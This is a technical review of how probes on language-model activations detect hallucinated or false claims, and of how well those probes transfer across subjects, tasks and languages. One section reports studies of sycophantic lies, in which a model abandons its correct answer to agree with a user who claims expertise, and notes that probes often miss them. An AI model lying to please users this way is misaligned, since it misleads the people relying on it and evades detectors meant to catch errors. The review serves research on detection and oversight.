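1. For each token in the text, it collects the attention weights from that token to the few tokens just before it, in every layer and attention head. Windows of one to five tokens worked best, and the researchers used two for Mistral 7B. That model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so every token gets 2,048 attention weights.
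2. It adds the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens at that position.
3. A small network compresses this list of numbers, and the head adds a learned marker that shows whether the token belongs to the claim.
4. A transformer with two layers processes the whole marked text, so the numbers for each token can draw on the others.
5. The head averages the results over the claim's tokens, and a small classifier turns the average into one number between 0 and 1. A high number means that the claim is probably false.

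To score Varnholt's birth year, the head marks the tokens of "born in 1921", and to score her place of study, it marks "studied in Vienna" in the same text. The head has about 10 million parameters, compared with Mistral's seven billion, and adds about 5% to the time needed to generate the text and compute the scores.

Nobody has a firm explanation of why attention to the last few tokens reveals errors. Shelmanov and colleagues suggest that attention weights reflect how strongly each step of generation depends on the earlier ones. In the biographies they studied, most attention heads had almost no correlation with errors, while a few had a moderate one. Attention to the immediately preceding token was the most informative, and the most useful layers were in the middle of the model. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, van Dijk (2026)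 used a simpler probe that measures how far each head's attention is from an even spread and predicts whether a whole answer is correct. Its signal was also concentrated in middle layers, and on names and numbers.

### From biographies to seven other subjects

For the main test, Shelmanov and colleagues trained the head and three other probes on claims from 3,300 biographies by Mistral 7B. They then had the same model write about 100 famous examples of each of eight subjects. The table gives the PR-AUC for finding false claims and the base rate (the score of a random detector).

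| Subject | Base rate | Mean token entropy | CCP | SAPLMA | Factoscope | Lookback Lens | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Films | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
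| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

Mean token entropy and CCP need no training. SAPLMA is a small neural network that scores each token from its hidden states and averages the scores over the claim. Factoscope combines hidden states with the ranks and similarities of the most likely tokens at each layer. In this test, it used the same transformer design as the uncertainty head. Two simpler likelihood scores, perplexity and the product of the token probabilities, did worse than CCP on every subject.

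The uncertainty head beats CCP on all eight subjects, by 0.10 to 0.23. SAPLMA beats CCP on biographies (0.54 against 0.50), but ties with it on films and loses to it on inventions (0.35 against 0.38). On landmarks, SAPLMA beats every other method, including the uncertainty head, but only by 0.01.

This is direct evidence that the ranking of the signals changes with the subject, but most of the gaps are small. The test set has only about 350 false claims about inventions, so a PR-AUC of 0.35 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.05 even if the claims are independent. Testing both signals on the same claims cancels some of that noise, but a lead of 0.03 could still easily be chance. The swap between two of the probes is more convincing, because Factoscope leads SAPLMA by 0.07 on biographies and trails it by 0.07 on landmarks.

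Every probe has a lower PR-AUC on the other subjects than on biographies, but much of the difference could come from the base rate rather than from worse probes. The detector from the earlier example would have a precision of 59% at the base rate for biographies but only 30% at the base rate for books and events.

Artworks are the best subject to compare with biographies because their base rate, 0.26, is close to that of biographies. From biographies to artworks, the uncertainty head's score falls by 0.10, SAPLMA's by 0.01 and CCP's by 0.12. CCP has no training data, so its fall suggests that errors about artworks are harder to find. The head's similar fall may have the same cause, rather than a mismatch with its training data. Training a second head on artworks and measuring how much better it did would separate the two causes.

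Some of the other subjects also overlap with biography, the subject the probe was trained on. The prompts ask about a film "and its cast", a book "and its author", an artwork "and its artist" and an invention "and its inventor", so the answers probably include many biographical claims. These claims can't explain the head's whole lead over CCP, because it still leads by 0.12 to 0.20 on cities, landmarks and events, where the prompts don't mention a person.

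Adding other subjects to the training data hardly helped. Shelmanov and colleagues trained the head on biographies plus every other subject except the one they were testing. PR-AUC rose by 0.02 on events and 0.01 on films and artworks, and stayed the same on the other four subjects. They take the small gains as a sign that more diverse data could help further. The head may also have already learned from biographies most of what carries over to other subjects. The extra set had only 700 texts across all subjects, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

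All the test subjects are famous, so the results don't show how well the head would work on an obscure landmark. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test claims, which may inflate the probes' lead over CCP. Mistral 7B is a small model from 2023, and newer models may make different kinds of errors.

### Hidden states and attention

Shelmanov and colleagues argue that hidden states carry a lot of information about the subject, so a probe that reads them is more likely to learn details that don't carry over. They compared different inputs to the same head on biographies held out from training:

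| Input to the head | PR-AUC |
|---|---|
| Hidden states only | 0.582 |
| Factoscope's inputs | 0.588 |
| Attention, probabilities and hidden states | 0.589 |
| Lookback Lens's inputs | 0.609 |
| Attention and probabilities | 0.642 |

Adding hidden states to the attention weights and probabilities made the head worse. Versions with hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, while attention-based versions could go more than ten passes without overfitting. Both the training and test data were biographies, so this result shows that hidden states make overfitting more likely, but not that they transfer badly to a new subject.

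The eight-subject results are mixed on that point. Factoscope has the same design as the uncertainty head but uses hidden states, and its deficit grows from 0.05 on biographies to an average of 0.08 on the other subjects. SAPLMA uses only hidden states, yet its deficit shrinks from 0.12 to an average of 0.09.

A change of language had a clearer effect. Shelmanov and colleagues trained probes on English biographies written by Google's Gemma 2 9B and tested them on biographies in Russian, Chinese and German. In English, two probes that read hidden states, SAPLMA (0.34) and Factoscope (0.35), scored slightly higher than CCP (0.31). In Chinese they scored 0.33 and 0.35, well below CCP's 0.44. The Chinese test included about 500 false claims, so this gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The two attention-based probes still beat CCP in Chinese, with 0.48 for Lookback Lens and 0.54 for the uncertainty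 head. But SAPLMA and Factoscope stayed ahead of CCP in Russian and German, so hidden-state probes don't fail in every new language.

*Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) is more pessimistic. It cites earlier experiments as evidence that SAPLMA and semantic entropy probes (which predict from hidden states how much sampled answers would vary) get much worse when the test domain differs from the training domain. The hidden-state probe's drop in performance on ParaRel in Seo and colleagues' experiment fits this view. But that probe could exploit large differences in accuracy between domains, and a probe for single claims may rely on them less.

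### From many subjects to biographies

In the eight-subject test, the probes lead only over likelihood, because the test doesn't include consistency or stated confidence. Two other studies compare probes with more signals. Both train their probes on LongFact, a set of prompts for long factual answers on 38 subjects, and test them on biographies. Some LongFact subjects may involve people, so biographies may not be entirely new to these probes.

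In *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B write the answers, split them into claims and label each claim with the help of Google searches. They measure balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of true claims that a signal passes and the share of false claims that it flags, so guessing scores 50%.

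| Method | LongFact, trained on LongFact | Biographies, trained on biographies | Biographies, trained on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false prompt | 69.9 | 72.3 | 72.3 |
| Stated probability | 53.4 | 56.3 | 56.3 |
| Consistency (20 samples) | 69.1 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| Probe on hidden states | 74.4 | 77.0 | 71.1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 76.1 | 78.2 | 74.7 |

The first three methods need no training, so their results for biographies are the same in both columns. The probe outperforms all three when its training data match the test. When trained on LongFact instead, it scores 5.9 points lower on biographies and falls below both consistency and the true-or-false prompt, a form of P(True). The fine-tuned model, a version of Llama trained to answer "True" or "False" about a claim, also scores lower when trained on LongFact but stays ahead of both methods.

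The final deficit of about one point is too small to interpret. The LongFact test set had only a few hundred claims, and if the biography set was similar in size, each result has a margin of error of around five points. The comparison does show that most or all of the probe's lead can disappear on a new subject. Part of the loss may come from the cut-off rather than from weaker separation of true and false claims. Balanced accuracy depends on the cut-off, and one chosen on LongFact could be wrong for biographies even if the probe still ranks the claims well.

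Han, Band and colleagues (2025) avoid that problem in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* by reporting AUROC. They feed each claim to the model as a separate sentence and apply a logistic regression or a set of decision trees to the last token's hidden state. Because each claim is a complete sentence, they don't need to find the matching words in the original text. The training sets had about 1,500 to 4,500 claims, and the test covered biographies of 30 people from Min and colleagues' collection.

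AUROC on biographies rose slowly with model size, from 0.73 for Llama 3.2 3B to 0.76 for Llama 3.1 405B. The probes did better than semantic entropy and P(True), and about as well as graph-based consistency or consistency combined with stated confidence. They needed roughly a hundredth of the computation of the most compute-intensive methods. So in both studies, hidden-state probes trained on LongFact and tested on biographies did about as well as good consistency methods, without the clear lead that trained probes have on material similar to their training data.

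For Llama 3.1 8B, Han and colleagues also tested transfer in both directions between LongFact and biographies. The best probe trained on LongFact scored 0.80 on held-out LongFact claims and 0.75 on biography claims. Training on biographies gave 0.86 on held-out biography claims but only 0.71 on LongFact. Probes trained on LongFact's many subjects therefore seem to transfer better than probes trained only on biographies.

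The real difference is probably smaller than the measured one. The researchers pooled all the claims before splitting them for validation, so claims about the same person could be in both the training and validation sets. With only 30 people in the data, recognising the person could account for much of the 0.86. The biography set for this model also had only half as many claims as the LongFact set, which may have made the reversed probe worse.

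### When the training data already cover the subject

A larger training set with many subjects might avoid the problem altogether. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built one for *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* from LongFact and LongFact++, their extension of LongFact with ten times as many prompts. The new prompts cover law, medicine, natural science, engineering, history, geography and the arts, as well as biographies and requests for citations.

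The probes score entities, such as names, dates, places and references, instead of claims. Claude Sonnet 4 finds the entities in each answer and checks them with web searches. The linear probe reads the hidden state of each token at a layer near the end of the model, and an entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last digits may be wrong, so averaging over all the tokens could hide the error. A second version also trains small adapters (extra weights inserted into the model's layers), which improve detection but can change what the model writes.

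The table gives the AUROC for two Llama models and notes what each test set has in common with the training data.

| Test set | Overlap with training data | Model | Perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Other prompts from the same set | 8B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| | | 70B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
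| HealthBench | New prompts, but training covers medicine | 8B | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| | | 70B | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | Other questions from the same set | 8B | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| | | 70B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH | None | 8B | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| | | 70B | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Only MATH, a set of mathematics problems, covers a subject outside the training data, and it also changes the task. HealthBench contains health questions from patients and professionals. Obeso and colleagues never trained on it, but their training prompts include medical topics as specific as the replication of viral DNA, so HealthBench tests whether a probe can handle a new kind of prompt on a familiar subject.

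The HealthBench result still shows that a probe with relevant training data can maintain its performance in medicine where likelihood gets worse. From LongFact to HealthBench, the scores of the three untrained signals fall by 0.06 to 0.11, while the linear probe's score changes by less than 0.01. For the 8B model, the probe's lead over the best untrained signal grows from 0.09 to 0.19.

These results are weaker evidence about consistency. To adapt semantic entropy to long text, the researchers cut the answer just before each entity and had the model continue it ten times. If one continuation gives a city and another a year, the method counts the difference as uncertainty. CCP tries to remove this same problem from likelihood. Comparing a finished claim with whole new answers, as Bouchard and colleagues do, could give a better result.

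The researchers also asked the models whether individual sentences from their own answers contained a hallucination. The AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Training the models to answer this question barely improved the AUROC. On long text, this signal also detects hallucinations much less well than a suitably trained probe.

On TriviaQA, token entropy does better than the linear probe for the 8B model (0.94 against 0.92), but the probe does clearly better for the 70B model. The choice of questions may have helped the untrained signals. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly five times out of five or not at all, which removed correct answers that the model gives only some of the time. Those are the true statements that entropy and consistency are most likely to wrongly flag as false.

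Short questions are a poor substitute for long training texts, though they are much cheaper to label. Linear probes trained only on TriviaQA stayed about 0.10 behind on LongFact, regardless of the number of training questions. Probes trained only on LongFact were less than 0.05 behind on TriviaQA.

Claude's labels in this study have some weaknesses. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. Claude caught 81% of 904 errors planted in paraphrased Wikipedia text, but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. It treats anything it can't verify as a hallucination, so a probe trained on its labels may partly learn which kinds of detail are hard to look up. Both the probe and Claude would then give an obscure medical reference a bad score, whether or not it exists. Labels from the larger Claude Opus 4 gave almost the same AUROC, but a model from the same family may share these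 weaknesses.

*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network, trained on labelled answers to the same LongFact and LongFact++ prompts. On four datasets, the probes again did better than token entropy and perplexity. Since this training set is as broad as the original, the result doesn't show how well a probe works on subjects missing from its training data.

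It is also unclear how much the breadth of the training data matters. Shelmanov and colleagues gained almost nothing from training on extra subjects, while Han and colleagues' reversed test suggests that broad training helps. Obeso and colleagues' training set was both broad and very large, at around 25,000 labelled answers, so breadth alone may not explain their results. A fair test would train one probe on biographies and another on many subjects, with the same number of claims and the same labeller, then try both on a subject absent from both training sets.

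### Using one model to check another

A probe needs the activations of the model it was built for, but a different model can have written the text. Han and colleagues fed claims written by other models to a Llama model and applied the probe to Llama's hidden states. For biographies by GPT-4o-mini, the AUROC rose from 0.62 with the 3B Llama model to 0.71 with the 405B model. Probes can therefore be used on text from closed models, although they work less well on such text.

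They also tested probes on the biographies from Min and colleagues, which were labelled by people. This removes the worry that a probe has only learned the habits of an automatic labeller. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.73 on biographies written by InstructGPT, 0.70 on those by ChatGPT and 0.63 on those by PerplexityAI. PerplexityAI's may be harder because it writes from search results that the Llama model isn't given.

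Obeso and colleagues found that their probes' AUROC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 on text by a different open model. A probe for Mistral Small 24B also worked about as well when trained on labelled text by Llama 3.1 8B as when trained on Mistral's own text. Training a probe for a new model therefore doesn't always require new labels, because the new model can process text already labelled for another model.

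Some 2026 work adapts these probes to new models and languages. *Gaokerena* (2026) builds on the uncertainty head to detect false claims by small Persian medical models. But all the subject-transfer results above come from models released in 2024 or earlier. SpanUQ reads a newer model, but its training data included biographies, so its biography results don't test transfer to a new subject.

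## Trained probes on new tasks

The tests in the previous section changed the subject of the text but nearly always kept the task of recalling facts and writing them down. Language models also solve arithmetic problems, work out whom a pronoun refers to and summarise documents. A probe that separates right from wrong answers well on one of these tasks often does little better than guessing on another. Signals that need no training can't fail in quite this way, so the probe can lose its top ranking on a new task.

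### An early test on ten datasets

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested probes on two versions of Mistral 7B and two of Llama 3 8B. Their ten datasets included trivia, film roles, mathematics, common-sense reasoning and the sentiment of film reviews. The models could answer at any length, but each question had one correct answer, and the researchers scored only that answer.

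They first found that a probe's performance depends on which token's hidden state it uses. If a model writes that the capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city, the probe works best on the hidden state for "Hartford", not the one at the end of the response. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model on TriviaQA, moving the probe from the last token of the response to the last token of the exact answer raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85.

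The table compares three signals for the instruction-tuned models, each applied to the exact answer. The lowest token score is a likelihood signal based on the answer's least expected token. Winobias consists of sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people.

| Model | Dataset | Lowest token score | P(True) | Probe trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
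| | Winobias | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| | Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| | Winobias | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| | Mathematics | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

The performance of the untrained signals varies a lot between tasks. For Llama, likelihood scores 0.06 higher than P(True) on trivia and 0.30 higher on mathematics, and both are weak on Winobias. The probe scores highest on every task, but in these results it was always trained on the same task it was tested on.

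Orgad and colleagues then tested every probe on the other nine datasets. Probes that had clearly beaten likelihood on their original task were usually no better than likelihood on a new one, and sometimes worse. Most of their AUROCs were above 0.5, suggesting some transfer, but the lowest token score usually had a similar AUROC on the same test data.

Even the AUROCs above 0.5 can overstate how well the probes work on new tasks. For each new dataset, the researchers recorded the larger of $a$ and $1-a$, where $a$ is the probe's AUROC, so a probe that ranked 80% of the pairs the wrong way round got 0.8. This is a reasonable way to test whether the activations contain usable information, but someone applying the probe to a new task without labels couldn't tell that its scores needed reversing.

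Probes did transfer among the datasets that test recall of facts, and among those that test common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models represent truthfulness in several "skill-specific" ways. They couldn't explain why probes transferred better from TriviaQA to mathematics than in the other direction.

### Two accurate probes that fail on each other's data

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, looked for a geometric reason. They used seven datasets:

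- TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, with questions on general topics;
- SQuAD, with questions about a supplied passage;
- BioASQ, with biology questions;
- SVAMP, with simple arithmetic problems, and GSM8K, with harder ones.

For each dataset, they trained a linear probe on the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B and tested it on all seven, giving 42 train-test pairs of different datasets. Probes transferred among the three general question sets, but less well between those sets and BioASQ or the two mathematics sets. Performance dropped substantially for most pairs.

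The weights $w$ of a linear probe define a direction in the space of hidden states, and an answer scores higher the further its hidden state lies along it. The usual measure of how closely two directions agree is their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A \cdot w_B}{\lVert w_A\rVert\,\lVert w_B\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Azizian and colleagues found values below 0.5 for most pairs of probes. TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well, had a value above 0.7.

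An invented model with only two numbers in its hidden state, $x$ and $y$, makes the problem easy to see:

| Answers | $x$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Factual, correct | 1 | 1 or −1 at random |
| Factual, wrong | −1 | 1 or −1 at random |
| Arithmetic, correct | 1 or −1 at random | 1 |
| Arithmetic, wrong | 1 or −1 at random | −1 |

A probe trained on factual answers uses only $x$. Its AUROC is 1 on factual answers and 0.5 on arithmetic, where $x$ is random. The arithmetic probe uses only $y$, so its AUROC is 1 on arithmetic and 0.5 on factual answers. The two probes have a cosine similarity of 0. On a third task in which correct answers had $x=-1$, the factual probe would rank every incorrect answer above every correct one, for an AUROC of 0.

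Yet one direction can serve both original tasks. Scoring each answer by $x+y$ gives correct factual answers 2 or 0 and wrong ones 0 or −2. The correct answer scores higher in three of the four equally common pairings of a correct and a wrong answer, and ties in the fourth, so the AUROC is 0.875. The same holds for arithmetic. If the irrelevant number varied only between 0.5 and −0.5, the AUROC would be 1 on both tasks. So a shared direction that works can exist even when training on each task separately produces probes at right angles.

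The paper's title also claims more than the cosines support. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions, the size of Qwen's hidden state, typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a value of 0.4 is much more agreement than chance would produce. Across pairs of datasets, cosine similarity explained only 35% of the variation in how much AUROC a probe lost.

Azizian and colleagues offer two more pieces of geometric evidence, neither conclusive. They trained probes that had to set most weights to zero, and for most pairs of tasks fewer than 15% of the remaining dimensions overlapped. But when several dimensions contain similar information, this kind of training tends to keep one and drop the rest, so two probes can use the same information and still look different. The researchers also plotted the hidden states and found a separate cluster for each task. The distance between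 clusters can't by itself lower the AUROC within a task, because shifting every answer's score by the same amount leaves their order unchanged, though it would make a fixed cut-off unreliable.

Their experiments with mixed training data are more informative. Probes trained on six of the datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that dataset. A detector made of 16 small neural networks did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six. Even the best weighted combination of the six datasets' probe directions, with weights chosen on the seventh, did worse than the seventh's own probe. But a single probe trained on all seven datasets did almost as well as the seven probes trained on one dataset each.

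### Faithfulness to a supplied text

Unlike a biography written from memory, a summary can be wrong because it contradicts its source, even if its claims are true. Suppose an article states that Ilse Varnholt died in Hamburg, but a model's summary of it states that she died in Bremen. If she did die in Bremen, a detector of false facts should pass the claim, but a detector of unfaithful summaries should flag it.

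*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied faithfulness with RAGTruth, a dataset in which human annotators marked the unsupported parts of responses to three tasks: answering questions from retrieved passages, describing a business from structured data, and summarising news. The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if any part was unsupported. They compared simple probes with ReDeEP, a leading method that estimates how much a response draws on the supplied text and how much on what the model learned in training. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B.

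| Task | Responses with a hallucination | ReDeEP, AUROC | Linear probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 52% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Description from data | 86% | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Summarization | 46% | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| All three pooled | | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Both methods do better on the pooled data than on any single task, the same effect seen with the popularity score in the earlier example. A rule that flags every description written from data and passes everything else reached 0.71 on the pooled data without using the content of the responses. This shortcut is easy to learn from the activations because prompts for the description task contain data in JSON format, and a linear probe recognised them perfectly.

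Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned five methods on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, where the overall AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.55. They also moved detectors between the three RAGTruth tasks. The linear probe's AUROC was 0.45 to 0.56 on a new task, but only 0.56 to 0.60 on the task it had trained on, because the researchers used the layer that had worked best on the pooled data. Since the AUROC was already low on the training task, it had little room to fall on a new one.

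The near-chance scores on SQuAD may also overstate the failure. For the linear probe, the published AUROC is within about 0.01 of its average recall in every transfer test, which would happen if the researchers computed it from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores. A bad cut-off can then bring the AUROC close to 0.5 even when the ranking is reasonable. This can't fully explain the low scores, because ReDeEP and the SAPLMA probe also scored only 0.52 and 0.55. However, the definition of an error also changed with the data. People labelled RAGTruth by marking unsupported passages, while for SQuAD a larger Llama model compared each answer with a reference answer.

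Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, got much better transfer from the same training set. Their probe reads the hidden states of a second model, the observer, which processes the supplied text, the question and the finished response but generates no text. The probe averages the states at a middle layer over the response and applies logistic regression. They trained it on 15,090 RAGTruth responses by six models. The table gives the range of AUROC across four observers on RAGTruth's test data and on HaluEval, a benchmark that the probe never trained on.

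| Task | RAGTruth | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.86–0.87 | 0.84–0.94 |
| Summarization | 0.77–0.84 | 0.64–0.70 |
| Description from data | 0.86–0.88 | |
| Dialogue | | 0.68–0.80 |

Three of the four observers scored higher on question answering in HaluEval than in RAGTruth, so HaluEval's questions are probably easier. RAGTruth contains no dialogue, which may explain the weaker results on dialogue. Missing training data can't explain the drop of 0.10 to 0.17 on summaries, because the training data includes them. Two datasets can share a task name but differ in their documents, the models that wrote the responses and the mistakes those models made.

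Several choices could explain why these results differ from those of Dubanowska and colleagues, who trained each probe on the last token. Rathmayr and colleagues found that averaging over the response beat reading a single token near its end by at least 0.10. They also limited how closely the probe could fit its training data. Without that limit, the probe on the largest observer reached an AUROC of 0.9995 in training but only 0.80 on new responses from the same dataset. But the two groups used different test sets, so their results don't show which choice made transfer possible.

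Rathmayr and colleagues also tested whether a probe for factual recall can detect unfaithful responses. They trained probes to predict whether models answered questions correctly without supplied text, using between 100,000 and 428,619 answers. On RAGTruth these probes scored 0.64 to 0.72, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 for probes trained on faithfulness labels. The two kinds of probe also differed in other ways, and removing the largest of these differences reduced the gap to between 0.08 and 0.21. This is the most direct evidence that a probe for false biographical claims would be poor at detecting unfaithful summaries, however much training data it had.

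### Kinds of truth that transfer and kinds that do not

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that models have only separate, task-specific truth directions. They wrote datasets for five kinds of truth: true by definition, true of the world, logically valid, true within a work of fiction, and ethically acceptable. Most items are single sentences, such as one about who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*. With Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

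Two more datasets concern lying. In the first, the model answers a science or mathematics question, then gets the same question from a user who claims expertise and prefers a different answer. If the model switches to the user's answer, the new answer counts as a sycophantic lie. In the second, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expects false statements. Ying and colleagues reverse the labels for this dataset, counting a true statement as a lie because it violates that expectation.

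Probes trained on the five ordinary kinds of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these two datasets. A probe trained on the reversed-expectation data scored about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. The reversed labels explain at least part of this. If the probe had learned to recognise literally true statements, it would have labelled them as lies, and its AUROC on ordinary statements would have been 0.

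Sycophancy could also affect factual text. A user might ask for a biography of Varnholt "who studied in Berlin", and the model might repeat Berlin although it would have written Vienna without the hint. A probe trained on ordinary biographies could well miss that error. The fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chat assistant seems to make such errors harder to detect. Probes trained on four of the ordinary kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version.

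Despite these failures, a single linear probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each, about as well as the best specialised probe. So one direction works for all of them, even though training on one dataset doesn't find it, just as neither probe in the two-number example finds $x+y$.

This result is compatible with Azizian and colleagues' findings because the two groups ran different tests. Ying and colleagues test their joint probe on new examples from the datasets used to train it. Azizian and colleagues also get good results when they do this with their seven datasets. Their failures occur when they leave one dataset out of training completely and test the probe on it. Both sets of results support using a single probe for a known list of tasks, but neither shows that the probe will work on a task missing from that list.

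Ying and colleagues also have a better way to compare directions. Ordinary cosine similarity gives every dimension the same weight, including those in which the activations barely vary and which therefore can't affect the ranking. Take two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their cosine similarity is −0.8, so they look almost opposite. But if the first number has a variance of 1 in the test data and the second a variance of only 0.01, both probes depend mostly on the first number. Weighting by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test data takes this into account:

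$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}} = \frac{1 - 0.09}{1 + 0.09} \approx 0.83$$

The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Such a close fit is unsurprising, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One probe was trained on the test dataset and ranks it almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores correlate with it must also rank well. The weighted cosine doesn't explain why some probes agree and others don't, but it does show that low ordinary cosines are weak evidence of separate truth directions.

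### Explanations for the failures

The most ambitious explanation is that a model represents different kinds of truth in different directions. Ying and colleagues found some support for this. They removed the directions that work across all their datasets from the activations, then those that only some of the datasets shared. New probes could still separate true from false within a single dataset, but were close to chance on the others. So task-specific directions exist alongside general ones, and a probe trained on one task may use both.

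But a truth direction can also change when only the prompt format changes. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on simple statements about which country a city is in, with and without the question "Is the following correct?" in front. The statements and labels were the same, yet the two directions were almost at right angles. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a well-known truth probe trained on bare factual statements can perform poorly on text in chat format. A new task usually brings a new prompt format, so some of the differences that seem to come from the kind of truth may come from the format instead.

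A second explanation is that probes learn cues that go with truth only in their training data. The JSON prompts in RAGTruth are one such cue, and the question-only classifier described earlier relied on others. Poulis and colleagues found that in layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, their probe for city statements was nearly perfect on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones. It had learned something like whether the city and the country belong together, which makes an ordinary sentence true and a negated one false. A probe trained the same way on the middle layers handled both kinds of sentence, so a failure to transfer can depend on the choice of layer.

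The kind of error may matter too. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, separate wrong answers by whether the model has learned the right one and by how certain it is. To find errors made despite knowledge, they took questions that a model answers correctly under a direct prompt and looked for other harmless prompts that lead it to answer wrongly. Adjusting the model's activations removed up to 22% of these errors but fewer than 8% of errors made without the knowledge, so the two kinds seem to differ inside the model. Probes for errors made despite knowledge also carried over between types of prompt.

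Orgad and colleagues' results suggest how this could hurt a probe. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained probes to recognise different patterns of error. The probes detected questions on which a model gave more than ten different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but were much worse at detecting those on which it mostly repeated the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67). If the errors in one task are mostly scattered guesses, a probe trained on that task can do well by detecting guesswork. It will then miss errors in another task where the model consistently repeats the same wrong answer.

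Poulis and colleagues come close to isolating this factor by using the same facts about cities and changing only what the model must do with them. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country got an AUROC of 0.57 on statements about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city statements got 0.82. The model needed no new type of knowledge, and its activations contained usable information about which statements were true. The extra counting changed where that information was, though the five-city statements were also longer, which could have contributed.

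The last explanation, too little variety in training, overlaps with the one about cues. In a training set with one format and one task, a cue and the truth may always occur together, and more data of the same sort will not separate them. Adding a second format breaks the link. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% in accuracy on new ones, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly. Azizian and colleagues' six datasets may have been too few. Obeso and colleagues trained their entity probes on very large and varied data, and these probes also kept an AUROC of about 0.85 on mathematics problems.

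Variety in the training data and misleading cues seem to explain more of the evidence than the idea that there are entirely separate kinds of truth. A strict version of that idea can't explain why joint probes work on every task they were trained on. But varied training data doesn't always help. Probes trained on the ordinary kinds of truth failed on sycophantic lies, and summaries remained hard for the grounding probes even when the training data included summaries. Success on a new task probably depends most on whether the training set includes something close to it in format, in the work the model has to do and in the errors the model makes.

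### Why changing the subject is easier

Moving a probe from biographies to cities or artworks changes little besides the facts. The model still recalls facts and writes them in encyclopaedic prose, and the same model labels the claims in the same way. Under any of these explanations, the probe should keep much of its accuracy, as Shelmanov and colleagues' uncertainty head did. Probes also transferred well among general question sets in tests by Orgad and colleagues and by Azizian and colleagues, which fits this pattern.

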